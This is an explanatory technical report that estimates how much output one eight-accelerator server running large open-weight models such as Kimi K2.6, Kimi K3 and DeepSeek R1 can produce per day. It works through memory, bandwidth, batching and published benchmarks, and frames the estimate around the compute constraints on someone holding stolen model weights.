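# How much work one eight-chip AI server can do, compared with human analysts, engineers and researchers

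## The question, and what a token and a node are

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips. The weights fit on a few ordinary disks, but the chips are harder to get. Suppose someone has the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and a single server with eight AI chips. How much work can that server do in a day, compared with human analysts, engineers and researchers?

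The question matters most when a model's weights are stolen. A developer that sells access to its model can refuse a customer or close an account, but it cannot cut off a thief this way, and the thief's main remaining constraint is computing power. Limits on chip sales restrict mass use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI ran its models in 2025 on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and few buyers could assemble that many under such limits. Some uses, though, need only a few running copies and no data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 turned published but not yet shipped security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies,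 had another downloadable model, Kimi K3, attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt and no active defenders on the network.

### Tokens, weights and the server

A token is the unit of text that a language model takes in and produces. It can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word, so 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. Epoch AI equates 380 words a minute over an eight-hour day, or 182,400 words, with about 240,000 tokens, which implies nearly the same rate, 0.76 words per token. Program code and other languages are split into tokens differently, so the conversion is only approximate.

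A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which is another word for weights. The largest downloadable models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a routing component picks a few experts for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, along with two that process every token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are therefore active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

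The number of active parameters largely determines the amount of arithmetic, since each one requires a multiplication and an addition per token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory is needed, because the next token may use any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

The memory needed for a given number of parameters depends on the number format, which is how many bits the server uses to store each weight. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. A model of 671 billion parameters therefore takes about 1,340 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, 670 GB at 8 and 335 GB at 4. (*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives 1,250 GB for the 16-bit case because it counts in powers of 1,024.) Using fewer bits can reduce accuracy,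 but often not by much. Patel and Singh describe a method that compresses finished models to three or four bits per weight with minimal loss. Moonshot AI went further and trained Kimi K3 for use with 4-bit weights. Some parts of that model, including its attention layers, use more bits per weight, so its file is somewhat larger than half a byte per parameter.

An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, with its own fast memory. Among current chips, the Nvidia H200 has 141 GB of memory and the AMD MI355X has 288 GB, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalogue from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. A node is one server with eight accelerators, joined by fast links so they can together run a model too big for any one of them. It is much smaller than the 72-accelerator racks that large providers now install.

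The node handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input, many tokens in parallel. During decode, it generates the output one step at a time, with each new token depending on all the text before it. To avoid reprocessing that text at each step, the node stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, named for the "keys" and "values" it holds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache for an 8,000-token input to Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, at about 0.28 GB.

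Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, but decode leaves them mostly idle because at each step the chips must fetch the weights from memory again and use them for just one new token per request. Processing many requests at once reduces this idle time, and the number of requests processed together is called the batch size. In Epoch AI's simplified model of a 72-accelerator rack running Kimi K2.6, each decode step moves 500 GB of weights regardless of the number of requests, and each request adds about 0.28 GB for its own cache. A step for 500 requests therefore moves about 640 GB in total, and a single read of the weights serves all 500 requests.

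Because of batching, there are also two measures of speed. Throughput is the number of tokens per second summed over all requests, and per-user speed is the number of output tokens per second that a single request receives. As the batch grows, per-user speed falls, while throughput rises until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Throughput matters more for a node's daily work, and per-user speed matters more to someone waiting for one answer.

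### Fresh input, cached input and output

A throughput figure means little unless we know which tokens it includes. Fresh input is text that the node has not yet processed and must run through prefill. Cached input is text whose results are already in the KV cache, so the node can reuse them with little computation. The node generates output tokens during decode. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists Moonshot AI's prices for the model, which give a rough idea of the difference in cost: $3.00 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15.00 for output, or fifty times the cached price.

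The distinction matters most for agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading the results. At each step, the model receives the whole history of the task as input. For example, an agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and run for 50 steps, writing 500 tokens and receiving 1,500 from a tool at each step. The totals are as follows.

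| Kind of token | Tokens over 50 steps | Cost at Kimi K3's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 83,500 | $0.25 |
| Cached input | 2,866,500 | $0.86 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.38 |

Two accurate reports of this agent's token count could differ by a factor of about 120, because it "used" about 3 million tokens but produced 25,000. Each cached token costs almost nothing, but there are so many that together they make up more than half the bill, so we can't leave them out.

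Published figures often combine the three kinds of token. Google has reported serving 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. Epoch AI assumed that this number included input, with eight input tokens for every output token, and estimated about 130 million output tokens per second. Benchmarks can also mix the kinds. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) reports a test on desktop workstations in which the apparent prefill speed was 518,067 tokens per second, because the software was skipping prompts it had already processed. The experimenters discarded that number and measured again with an empty cache and new text.

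To get from a rate to a day's output, multiply by the number of seconds in a day:

tokens per day = tokens per second × 86,400

A node that generates 1,000 output tokens per second produces 86.4 million a day, and one that generates 5,000 produces 432 million. Both figures assume the node runs at full load for 24 hours, so it would do three times as much in a day as a person working an eight-hour shift at the same speed.

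### Stand-ins for the closed models

The obvious targets for theft are closed models, which their developers offer only as a service. The sizes of the leading closed models are not public. Patel and Singh cite an unconfirmed report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, has about 1.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI could only narrow GPT-5 to between 50 and 300 billion active parameters.

Large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have to stand in for them. Four are useful because they span the plausible sizes and outsiders can run them and measure the results. DeepSeek R1 was released in January 2025, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, gives its dimensions. Kimi K2.6 followed in April 2026, and its active parameter count below comes from *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the first model of that series. The numbers for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)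 and describe a preview version, while SemiAnalysis puts the final release at 1.7 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 was released in July 2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | about 335 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | about 500 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | about 800 GB |
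| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | about 1,400 GB |

The last column is half a byte per parameter, and a node also needs room for the KV cache. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, at least eight times what a node has. The active parameter counts are below or near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, so a stolen closed model might well need more arithmetic per token than any of these four.

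How far the best open models trail the closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a composite index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, so K3's dimensions should apply to it too.

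Other broad measures give a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capability, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Estimates differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which its developers placed three to six months behind on reasoning and CAISI placed about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, two of which used non-public material. Hidden tests deserve more weight because a developer cannot tune a model to them. Three months is therefore probably the low end, and for some kinds of work the lag is more than twice that. All these comparisons exclude models that laboratories have built but not released, which a thief might prefer.

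### The chain of the calculation

Getting from a node to a number of workers takes five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Node output:** how many tokens of each kind the node handles in a day.
2. **Human output:** how much a person reads, writes and thinks in a working day, expressed in tokens.
3. **Conversion rule:** how many model tokens count as one person's day of work.
4. **Discount for quality:** what part of the model's work is good enough to use.
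5. **Number of chips:** how many accelerators a workforce of a given size would need.

Written as a formula, with *N* for the node's tokens per day, *C* for the model tokens that replace one worker-day, and *q* for the discount:

workers per node = *q* × *N* ÷ *C*

The result is a workforce-equivalent, the number of people whose daily work the node would match under the chosen rule. *C* accounts for human output. The simplest rule treats a model token and a human token as equal, so *C* is the number of tokens a person processes in a day.

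Epoch AI has done most of this calculation for a whole company, and its results suggest that the weakest step is converting tokens into workers. It estimated that GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. The equal-tokens rule, which uses the speed of human thought to set a worker-day at 240,000 tokens, converts that to roughly 80 million "digital workers". A second rule starts from finished tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, so the same 19 trillion tokens correspond to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two rules, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These figures cover only the tasks that the model can do.

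Both rules assume the same hardware. The gap between them, a factor of 3 to 33, comes entirely from *C*, so a better measurement of *N* would not narrow it. The same uncertainty carries over to the last step, which divides the desired workforce by the workers per node and multiplies by eight. This gives the number of chips, which is what a limit on chip sales restricts.

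## How memory and bandwidth limit what a node can produce

Three hardware properties determine *N*, the number of tokens a node handles in a day. Memory capacity limits the size of the model and the number of requests the node can process at once. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips read their memory, is the main limit on decode speed, and the arithmetic rate is the main limit on prefill speed. Manufacturers publish all three, so anyone can estimate a node's output without owning one, but these estimates tend to be several times too high.

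### Which models fit

The table shows how many gigabytes remain on eight chips after loading each of the four open-weight models. "No" means the weights alone exceed the node's memory.

| Model and format | Weights (GB) | 8 H100 (640 GB) | 8 H200 (1,128 GB) | 8 B200 (1,440 GB) | 8 B300 or MI355X (2,304 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 8 bits | 671 | no | 457 | 769 | 1,633 |
| DeepSeek R1, 4 bits | 335 | 305 | 793 | 1,105 | 1,969 |
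| Kimi K2.6, 8 bits | 1,000 | no | 128 | 440 | 1,304 |
| Kimi K2.6, 4 bits | 500 | 140 | 628 | 940 | 1,804 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8 bits | 1,600 | no | no | no | 704 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4 bits | 800 | no | 328 | 640 | 1,504 |
| Kimi K3, 8 bits | 2,800 | no | no | no | no |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,561 | no | no | no | 743 |

The last row uses the size of the Kimi K3 file that Moonshot AI released, which the cloud company Hyperstack measured at 1,561 GB. That is about 160 GB more than the model would take at half a byte per parameter, and the extra makes it too big for eight B200s. SemiAnalysis lists each B200 at 180 GB, which gives 1,440 GB in total and leaves the model 121 GB over. If each chip has 192 GB, the total is 1,536 GB and the model is 25 GB over. It does fit on eight B300s, even though SemiAnalysis counts only 268 GB of each chip's 288 GB as usable, which lowers the figure in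 the last column by 160 GB.

Operators' experience matches the table. The hosting company Umans found that serving the model takes at least one B300 node or two B200 nodes (*Kimi K3 from day zero*, 2026). The cloud company Lambda also used two B200 nodes. Older chips work if there are enough of them. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s in four servers, and Nvidia's set-up uses 32 H200s. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, but the model can run on fewer. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has a file of the same size and also runs on one B300 node, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

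Nvidia's recipe for Kimi K2.6 uses only four B200s, so an eight-chip server can run two independent copies of the model.

### How leftover memory caps the batch

The memory that the weights leave free holds the KV cache, which limits the batch size:

requests at once = (node memory − weights) ÷ (cache per token × tokens per request)

Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, calculate the cache per token for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Each of the 61 layers stores two short vectors per token, with 512 and 64 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache is (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 bytes, or about 70 KB per token. The older Llama 405B needs 516 KB. Kimi K2.6 has the same number of layers and type of attention as the DeepSeek models, but Epoch AI assumed one byte per number, which gives 35 KB per token. This matches Epoch AI's figure of 0.28 GB for an 8,000-token input.

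Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits leaves 940 GB of memory for requests on eight B200s. A request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens takes up about 0.32 GB by the time it finishes, so about 3,000 fit at once. With 128,000 input tokens, each request takes up about 4.5 GB, so about 200 fit.

The real cap can be much lower, because the formula assumes that the node stores each request's cache only once. If the chips split the arithmetic of every layer, each chip needs its own copy of this compressed cache, and the cap of 3,000 falls to about 370. Giving each chip its own requests avoids the copies, but every chip must then hold a full set of attention weights, about 11 GB for DeepSeek's models. The choice has a large effect. When Umans ran Kimi K3 on sixteen B200s, a serving program that spread each request's cache over all sixteen chips had room for 22.7 million tokens, while another had room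 for 3.3 million.

Once the cache outgrows the memory, the node must discard stored results and recompute them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe this for Kimi K3 on eight B300s, which had room to cache about 3.25 million tokens. On long agent tasks, throughput stopped rising beyond eight concurrent requests. The share of input reused from the cache fell below 10%, compared with a theoretical 95%.

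More memory does not always help. At each decode step, a chip has to read all the weights and caches in use, so it can only use as much memory as it can read in the time allowed for that step. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds (ms) to read its full 80 GB (Erdil, 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*), so extra memory on that chip would sit unused at speeds above about 41 tokens per second per user. The same calculation for a B200, with 180 GB of memory and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, gives 22.5 ms, or about 44 tokens per second per user.

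### The time for each stage

Chips can fetch the next weights while they calculate with the current ones. To a good approximation, each stage therefore takes as long as the slower of the two activities:

stage time = the longer of (operations ÷ arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

The number of operations comes from the active parameters and from attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the text before it:

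operations per token = 2 × active parameters + attention

attention = 4 × layers × heads × head size × context length

"Heads" are the parallel comparisons within a layer, and the context length is the number of earlier tokens. The first term is the same for every token, but the attention term grows in proportion to the context length. The total attention computation for a prompt therefore grows with the square of the prompt's length.

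The total number of operations in prefill is the operations per token times the number of input tokens in all requests. The node reads the weights once and writes the new cache entries, so arithmetic takes much longer than data movement.

In decode, the amount of data moved grows with the batch:

bytes per decode step = weights + batch size × cache per request

An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 such steps, so data movement outweighs arithmetic. The compressed cache of the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 models cuts the bytes per request, but it roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic in decode because each comparison uses vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. Erdil finds that models of this type often become limited by attention arithmetic at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, whereas models with conventional attention remain limited by cache reads.

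### Why batching raises throughput and slows each user

For a model without experts and with short texts, Erdil gives a simple formula for the best batch size. It is the batch at which arithmetic takes exactly as long as reading the weights:

best batch = bytes per weight × arithmetic rate ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A B200 performs 9 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and reads 8 TB/s from memory, so the formula gives about 280 requests. Adding a request barely lengthens the step until that number is reached, after which step time grows in proportion to the number of requests.

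A mixture-of-experts model needs far larger batches than a dense model. Kimi K2.6 uses only 1/31 of its parameters for each token, but a large batch uses all of them. The best batch is therefore 31 times as large, or about 8,800 requests, ignoring cache reads. Only about 3,000 requests of moderate length fit in memory, so a B200 node running this model in decode runs out of memory long before it uses all its arithmetic capacity.

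Small batches also gain less from sharing, because different tokens use different experts. If *s* is the number of experts divided by the number active per token, and the model chooses them at random, a batch of *b* requests uses this share of the experts:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*

Kimi K2.6 uses 8 of 384 experts, so *s* is 48. For a single request, the node reads about 16 GB of weights per step. A batch of 64 requests uses 74% of the experts, so the node reads about 370 GB, or 5.8 GB per request. This is less than a threefold reduction per request, compared with a 64-fold reduction in a conventional model, where all 64 requests would share one read. With 500 requests, the node reads the whole model, which comes to 1 GB per request. Mazurek and Schreiber apply the same formula to DeepSeek's models and treat the whole model as loaded above 128 requests. Their small-batch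 measurements were somewhat better than predicted, which they attribute to real text using some experts more than others.

SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* shows the trade-off on real hardware. The two Kimi models share one architecture. The measurements below come from one copy of the model running on four B200s, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. Throughput counts both input and output tokens.

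| Requests at once | Experts read per step (from the formula) | Total tokens/s per chip | Output tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 947 | 111 |
| 8 | 16% | 1,537 | 91 |
| 16 | 29% | 2,319 | 67 |
| 32 | 49% | 3,203 | 47 |
| 64 | 74% | 3,879 | 32 |

With sixteen times as many requests, the chips did about four times as much work, and each user waited about 3.5 times as long per token.

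Batching helps less with long texts, because requests share the model's weights but not their caches. At 128,000 tokens of context, each request to Kimi K2.6 adds a 4.5 GB cache that the chips must read at every step, and the caches of 110 requests together are as large as the model. Epoch AI estimated the total output of all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips running this model. The estimate fell from 20 billion to 500 million output tokens per second when prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. This fortyfold drop assumes that the chips process every prompt from scratch, so it overstates the loss for work with a lot of cached input.

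Even with the smallest batch, there is a limit to how fast a node can generate tokens for one user. The chips must exchange partial results several times per layer, and each exchange takes some time even when it carries little data. Erdil's estimates of these delays imply that a 61-layer model on eight chips loses about 3 ms per step, in addition to the time it takes to read the weights. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges, so beyond a certain number of chips the speed falls. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek V3 on H100s reaches its top speed of about 215 tokens per second with 14 chips. According to SemiAnalysis, eight B200s have enough bandwidth to give one user of the model GLM-5 about 3,000 tokens per second, but the fastest conventional set-up in its data reached only 181, on a 72-chip rack. Specialised software called TileRT reached 340 on eight B200s by running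 the whole decode process as one continuous program, but it can serve only one request at a time.

Commercial providers weigh speed as well as cost when choosing a point on this curve. Erdil best fit their 2024 prices and speeds by assuming that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of the speed at which it arrives. Someone who wants a node to do as much work as possible overnight has no reason to give up that much throughput for speed. Throughput at low per-user speeds is therefore a better guide to how a thief would run a stolen model than the speeds of public services.

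### Kimi K2.6 on eight B200s

Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack can be scaled down to one node. The rack performs 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and reads 576 TB per second from memory. A node of eight B200s performs 72 quadrillion operations and reads 64 TB per second, so it has a tenth of the rack's computing speed and a ninth of its memory bandwidth. The scaled-down model keeps Epoch AI's prompts of 8,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens and 500 GB of weights.

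During prefill, each token in a batch of *B* requests needs 2 × 32 billion operations for the weights, so an 8,000-token prompt needs about 510 trillion, which takes the node 7 ms. Attention brings the total to about 10 ms per request. The node reads the weights once for the whole batch, which takes 500 GB ÷ 64 TB/s, or 7.8 ms.

In decode, the node reads the weights 1,000 times, which takes 7,800 ms. Reading one request's cache takes 0.0044 ms per step, or 4.4 ms over the full answer. Epoch AI gives two figures for the arithmetic per request on the rack, 0.3 ms in one place and 0.5 ms in its final sum. The 0.5 ms figure is equivalent to 5 ms on the node.

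| Time for *B* requests | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens each | 10*B* ms | about 8 ms |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens each | 5*B* ms | 7,800 + 4.4*B* ms |

If the node finishes one stage before starting the other, a batch of 740 requests takes 7.4 seconds for prefill and 11.1 seconds for decode. The node therefore produces 740,000 output tokens in 18.5 seconds, or about 40,000 per second.

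Chunked prefill makes use of the idle capacity. The serving software cuts new prompts into pieces and processes a piece alongside each decode step, so that the arithmetic units work on prompts while the memory system supplies decode. The total time is then the larger of the two column sums:

time per batch = the longer of 15*B* ms and (7,808 + 4.4*B*) ms

The two are equal at about 740 requests, where the batch takes 11.1 seconds. At that size, the node produces about 67,000 output tokens per second, or about 90 for each user. Larger batches slow each user down without increasing total output. Epoch AI notes that the overlap works less well for attention, which matters more with long prompts. Chunking also prevents long pauses. When Umans turned it on for Kimi K3 on one B300 node, the longest gap between two tokens fell from about 22 seconds to 1.26 seconds.

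### Correcting the estimate

No real system reaches the speeds on its data sheet, so Epoch AI fitted three corrections to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 from SemiAnalysis' benchmark, InferenceX. By its estimate, a node achieves 65% of its rated arithmetic speed and 30% of its rated memory bandwidth, and each step has a fixed delay of 5 ms. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data. The 5 ms delay is plausible given the 3 ms from Erdil's estimates.

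On the node, the corrected times are 23*B* ms for arithmetic and 26,000 + 14.7*B* ms for data movement, plus 5,000 ms of delays. Reading all the weights takes 26 ms per step, and the delay brings each step to at least 31 ms. Once the batch uses every expert, each user can therefore receive at most about 32 tokens per second, below the 35 that Epoch AI sets as the minimum for a usable service.

Speculative decoding closes that gap. A small, fast "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, and the method is designed so that the output has the same statistical distribution as without it. If the large model accepts each guess with probability *α* and the draft model proposes *γ* tokens, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per step as:

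tokens per step = (1 − *α*^*γ*) ÷ (1 − *α*)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four guesses, this is about 3, the same gain in decode that Epoch AI assumes. Data movement for the batch falls to about 8,700 + 4.9*B* ms and the delays to about 1,700 ms. Arithmetic stays at 23*B* ms if we ignore the work spent on rejected guesses. At 35 tokens per second per user, the node can serve about 1,170 requests at once and produce about 41,000 output tokens per second. This is close to a tenth of Epoch AI's corrected figure for the rack, 400,000.

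The threefold gain is not guaranteed, because a busy node may lack the spare arithmetic capacity to check guesses, and the draft model takes up memory. When Umans tested the method for Kimi K3 on sixteen B200s with eight concurrent requests, output fell by 27%. The software checked eight positions per step but kept only 1.2 tokens on average. Umans expects better results once the software can adjust the number of guesses to the load.

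### Why a node does better inside a cluster

An operator with several nodes can run prefill and decode on separate servers, so that incoming prompts do not interrupt answers in progress and each server can use settings suited to its task. Umans found that two B300 nodes arranged this way produced 1,163 output tokens per second with Kimi K3, while every user received at least 32 per second. A single node produced 552 at a similar speed per user. The gain per node was only about 5%, so the main benefit of the split in this test was serving more users without slowing them down.

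Spreading the experts over more chips brings a larger gain. Each chip holds 96 of Kimi K2.5's 384 experts in every layer when four chips share the model, but only 24 when sixteen do, so it has less to read at every step and more room for caches. Each expert also receives tokens from a larger combined batch. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, a 72-chip rack peaked at 12,587 total tokens per second per chip, against 4,021 for the best single-node B200 set-up.

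Fast links make this possible. The chips exchange data about 120 times per step, twice in each of 60 layers. Each chip in the rack has a 1.8 TB/s link. Links between ordinary B200 servers are about 36 times slower, so joining several of them with standard network cards does not give the same result as a rack. The rack's advantage also depends on the speed each user needs. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* lists 5,601 total tokens per second per chip for the newest rack and 3,504 for the B300, which reduces the advantage from a factor of 3 to 1.6.

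### Why measured output is lower

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* reports a peak rate for Kimi K2.6 of 10,053 tokens per second per chip, counting both input and output. The estimate of 41,000 tokens per second for the node counts only output, and works out to about 5,100 per chip. Adding the eight input tokens that go with each output token raises it to about 46,000 per chip, more than four times the measured peak. The B300 also has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic of the B200, so an estimate for the B300 would exceed the measured peak by even more.

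The gap is wider when per-user speeds are similar, with the estimate about nine times too high. The estimate is based on 35 tokens per second for each user, but the B300 produced only 5,068 total tokens per second per chip when each user received 30. The peak of 10,053 must come from a run in which each user received tokens more slowly.

The error was already in the full-rack figure before it was scaled down to a node. Epoch AI's corrected estimate for a full rack works out to about 50,000 total tokens per second per chip, four times the 12,587 that SemiAnalysis measured on such a rack. Epoch AI acknowledges that its uncorrected model overestimated throughput in the test runs by a factor of five on average, but its corrections lower the full-rack estimate only from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. It argues that the error shrinks at high throughput. However, the largest test runs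 used far fewer chips than a rack, so the corrected figure is an extrapolation.

The formula is much more accurate at the batch sizes SemiAnalysis tested. For 64 requests on four B200s without speculative decoding, the corrected version predicts about 3,200 total tokens per second per chip, and the measured rate was 3,879. Bandwidth is the main limit at that size, so the formula's treatment of bandwidth is reasonable, though its estimate is a little low. The formula becomes less accurate at batches of around a thousand, where arithmetic becomes the limit and the assumed 65% efficiency matters most.

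A separate test suggests that 65% is far too high for prefill. The developers of the serving program vLLM (2026) measured prefill alone for DeepSeek R1, in a 4-bit format on two GB300 chips, at 22,476 tokens per second per chip. R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token and each chip is rated at 15 quadrillion operations per second, so the measured rate is 11% of the roughly 203,000 tokens per second that the rating would allow. The newer DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 7,360 in the same software, which the developers said still had significant room for improvement.

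Adjusted for Kimi K2.6's smaller active size and the B300's slightly lower arithmetic rate, the R1 result corresponds to about 23,000 prefill tokens per second per chip. At that rate, a chip that did only prefill could support at most about 26,000 total tokens per second on this workload, so software this slow at prefill cannot reach 46,000. The formula gives a result close to the measurement when it uses the slower prefill rate and leaves out chunked prefill and speculative decoding. For 512 requests on eight B300s, prefill takes 22 seconds and decode 38.5 seconds, or about 9,500 total tokens per second per chip. The batch size of 512 is a guess, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows that slow prefill and imperfect overlap are enough to explain the gap.

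Several things keep prefill below the rated speed. The rating applies to 4-bit arithmetic, but serving software typically uses 4 bits for the experts and wider, slower formats for attention. Chips wait for each other when some experts receive more tokens than others. For the best individual routines, Mazurek and Schreiber cite about 78% of the rated speed in 8-bit expert arithmetic and 66% in attention, and they subtract a further 10% for overhead. Even multiplied together, these losses do not bring prefill down to 11% of the rated speed, so much of the remaining loss probably comes from software that does not yet use the newest chips well.

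The number format of the weights can reduce output by another factor of two or more. Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K2.6 with weights in INT4, a 4-bit integer format that the B200's 4-bit units cannot process directly. The chip has to convert the weights to a wider format, for which its rated speed is at most half as high. Operators can instead convert the weights once to NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format. In SemiAnalysis' B200 tests, this raised the peak from 1,791 to 3,879 total tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B300 · Precision Comparison* shows a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 times on the B300, depending on per-user speed, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. All the B300 rates at set per-user speeds already use a 4-bit floating-point format, so the number format does not explain why they fall short of the estimate. But someone who runs the downloaded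 weights unchanged should expect much less than the published rates.

For an isolated node, the measured peak is a better starting point than the theoretical one. Eight B300s at 10,053 tokens per second each process about 80,000 tokens per second, of which about 8,900 are output. Better software might raise output toward the theoretical 41,000 tokens per second, but an operator who stole only the weights would have to use public serving software or write something better.

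## Measured output of a node in tokens per day

Eight B300s running Kimi K2.6 at the measured peak of 8,900 output tokens per second would produce about 770 million tokens a day. Other published measurements of eight-chip servers range from under 20 million to about 6 billion tokens a day. The model, the prompt length, the number of simultaneous requests and the method of counting tokens contribute as much to that range as the hardware does.

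### DeepSeek's service in February 2025

Benchmarks use artificial requests, so figures from a working service are a useful check. The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for its public V3 and R1 service covering 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them, and Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site, gave the same totals on 1 March. DeepSeek ran both models at 8 bits on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

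| Kind of token | Whole service, one day | Per node, one day | Per node, one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 266 billion | 1.17 billion | 13,600 |
| Cached input | 342 billion | 1.51 billion | 17,500 |
| Output | 168 billion | 741 million | 8,600 |

DeepSeek also quoted a much higher rate of 14,800 output tokens per second per node, or 1.28 billion a day, but only for nodes that did nothing but decode. Other nodes did only prefill, and each processed 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached tokens. At those rates, the day's input required about 95 nodes and its output about 131, for a total of about 227, almost exactly the average number in use. About 42% of the nodes therefore produced no output, and averaging over all of them gives 8,600 output tokens per second per node. A single node has to do both jobs, so 741 million a day is the fairer figure.

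Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies that a decode node was handling about 700 requests at once. The average output token had 4,989 tokens before it, so these requests were shorter than the 8,000-token prompts in most of the 2026 tests below.

The 741 million tokens per day is one node's share of a large cluster's output, and an isolated H800 node could not have matched it. DeepSeek ran decode in groups of 18 nodes, or 144 chips, so that each chip held only two of the model's 256 selectable experts per layer, plus one expert that processes every token. Some of the selectable experts were duplicated across chips. Prefill ran in groups of four nodes.

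It also leaves out most idle time, because when demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved nodes to research and training, and these were not counted. At the daily peak, 278 nodes were serving users. If DeepSeek had kept all 278 available around the clock, the output per node would have been 604 million tokens a day, or 18% less.

### The same method with public software

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an attempt to match DeepSeek's own serving software using SGLang, a free serving program. SGLang's developers used 12 servers with eight H100s each, prompts of 2,000 tokens, and the same division between prefill and decode nodes as DeepSeek. They measured 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node, or 4.5 billion and 1.9 billion a day.

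No single node both processed input and generated output, so these rates need the same correction. DeepSeek's service took in 3.6 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, a cluster running at SGLang's rates would average about 8,800 output tokens per second per node, or 760 million a day. This is within 3% of DeepSeek's own result. The match is partly a coincidence, because DeepSeek's requests were longer and more than half of their input came from the cache. Someone with stolen weights could have come close to DeepSeek's output per node using free software, but would have needed about a dozen nodes.

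Nodes with weaker chips produce fewer tokens. In September 2025, SGLang reached 5,700 output tokens per second per node, or about 490 million a day, on the H20. The H20 is another chip for the Chinese market, with far less arithmetic power than the H800.

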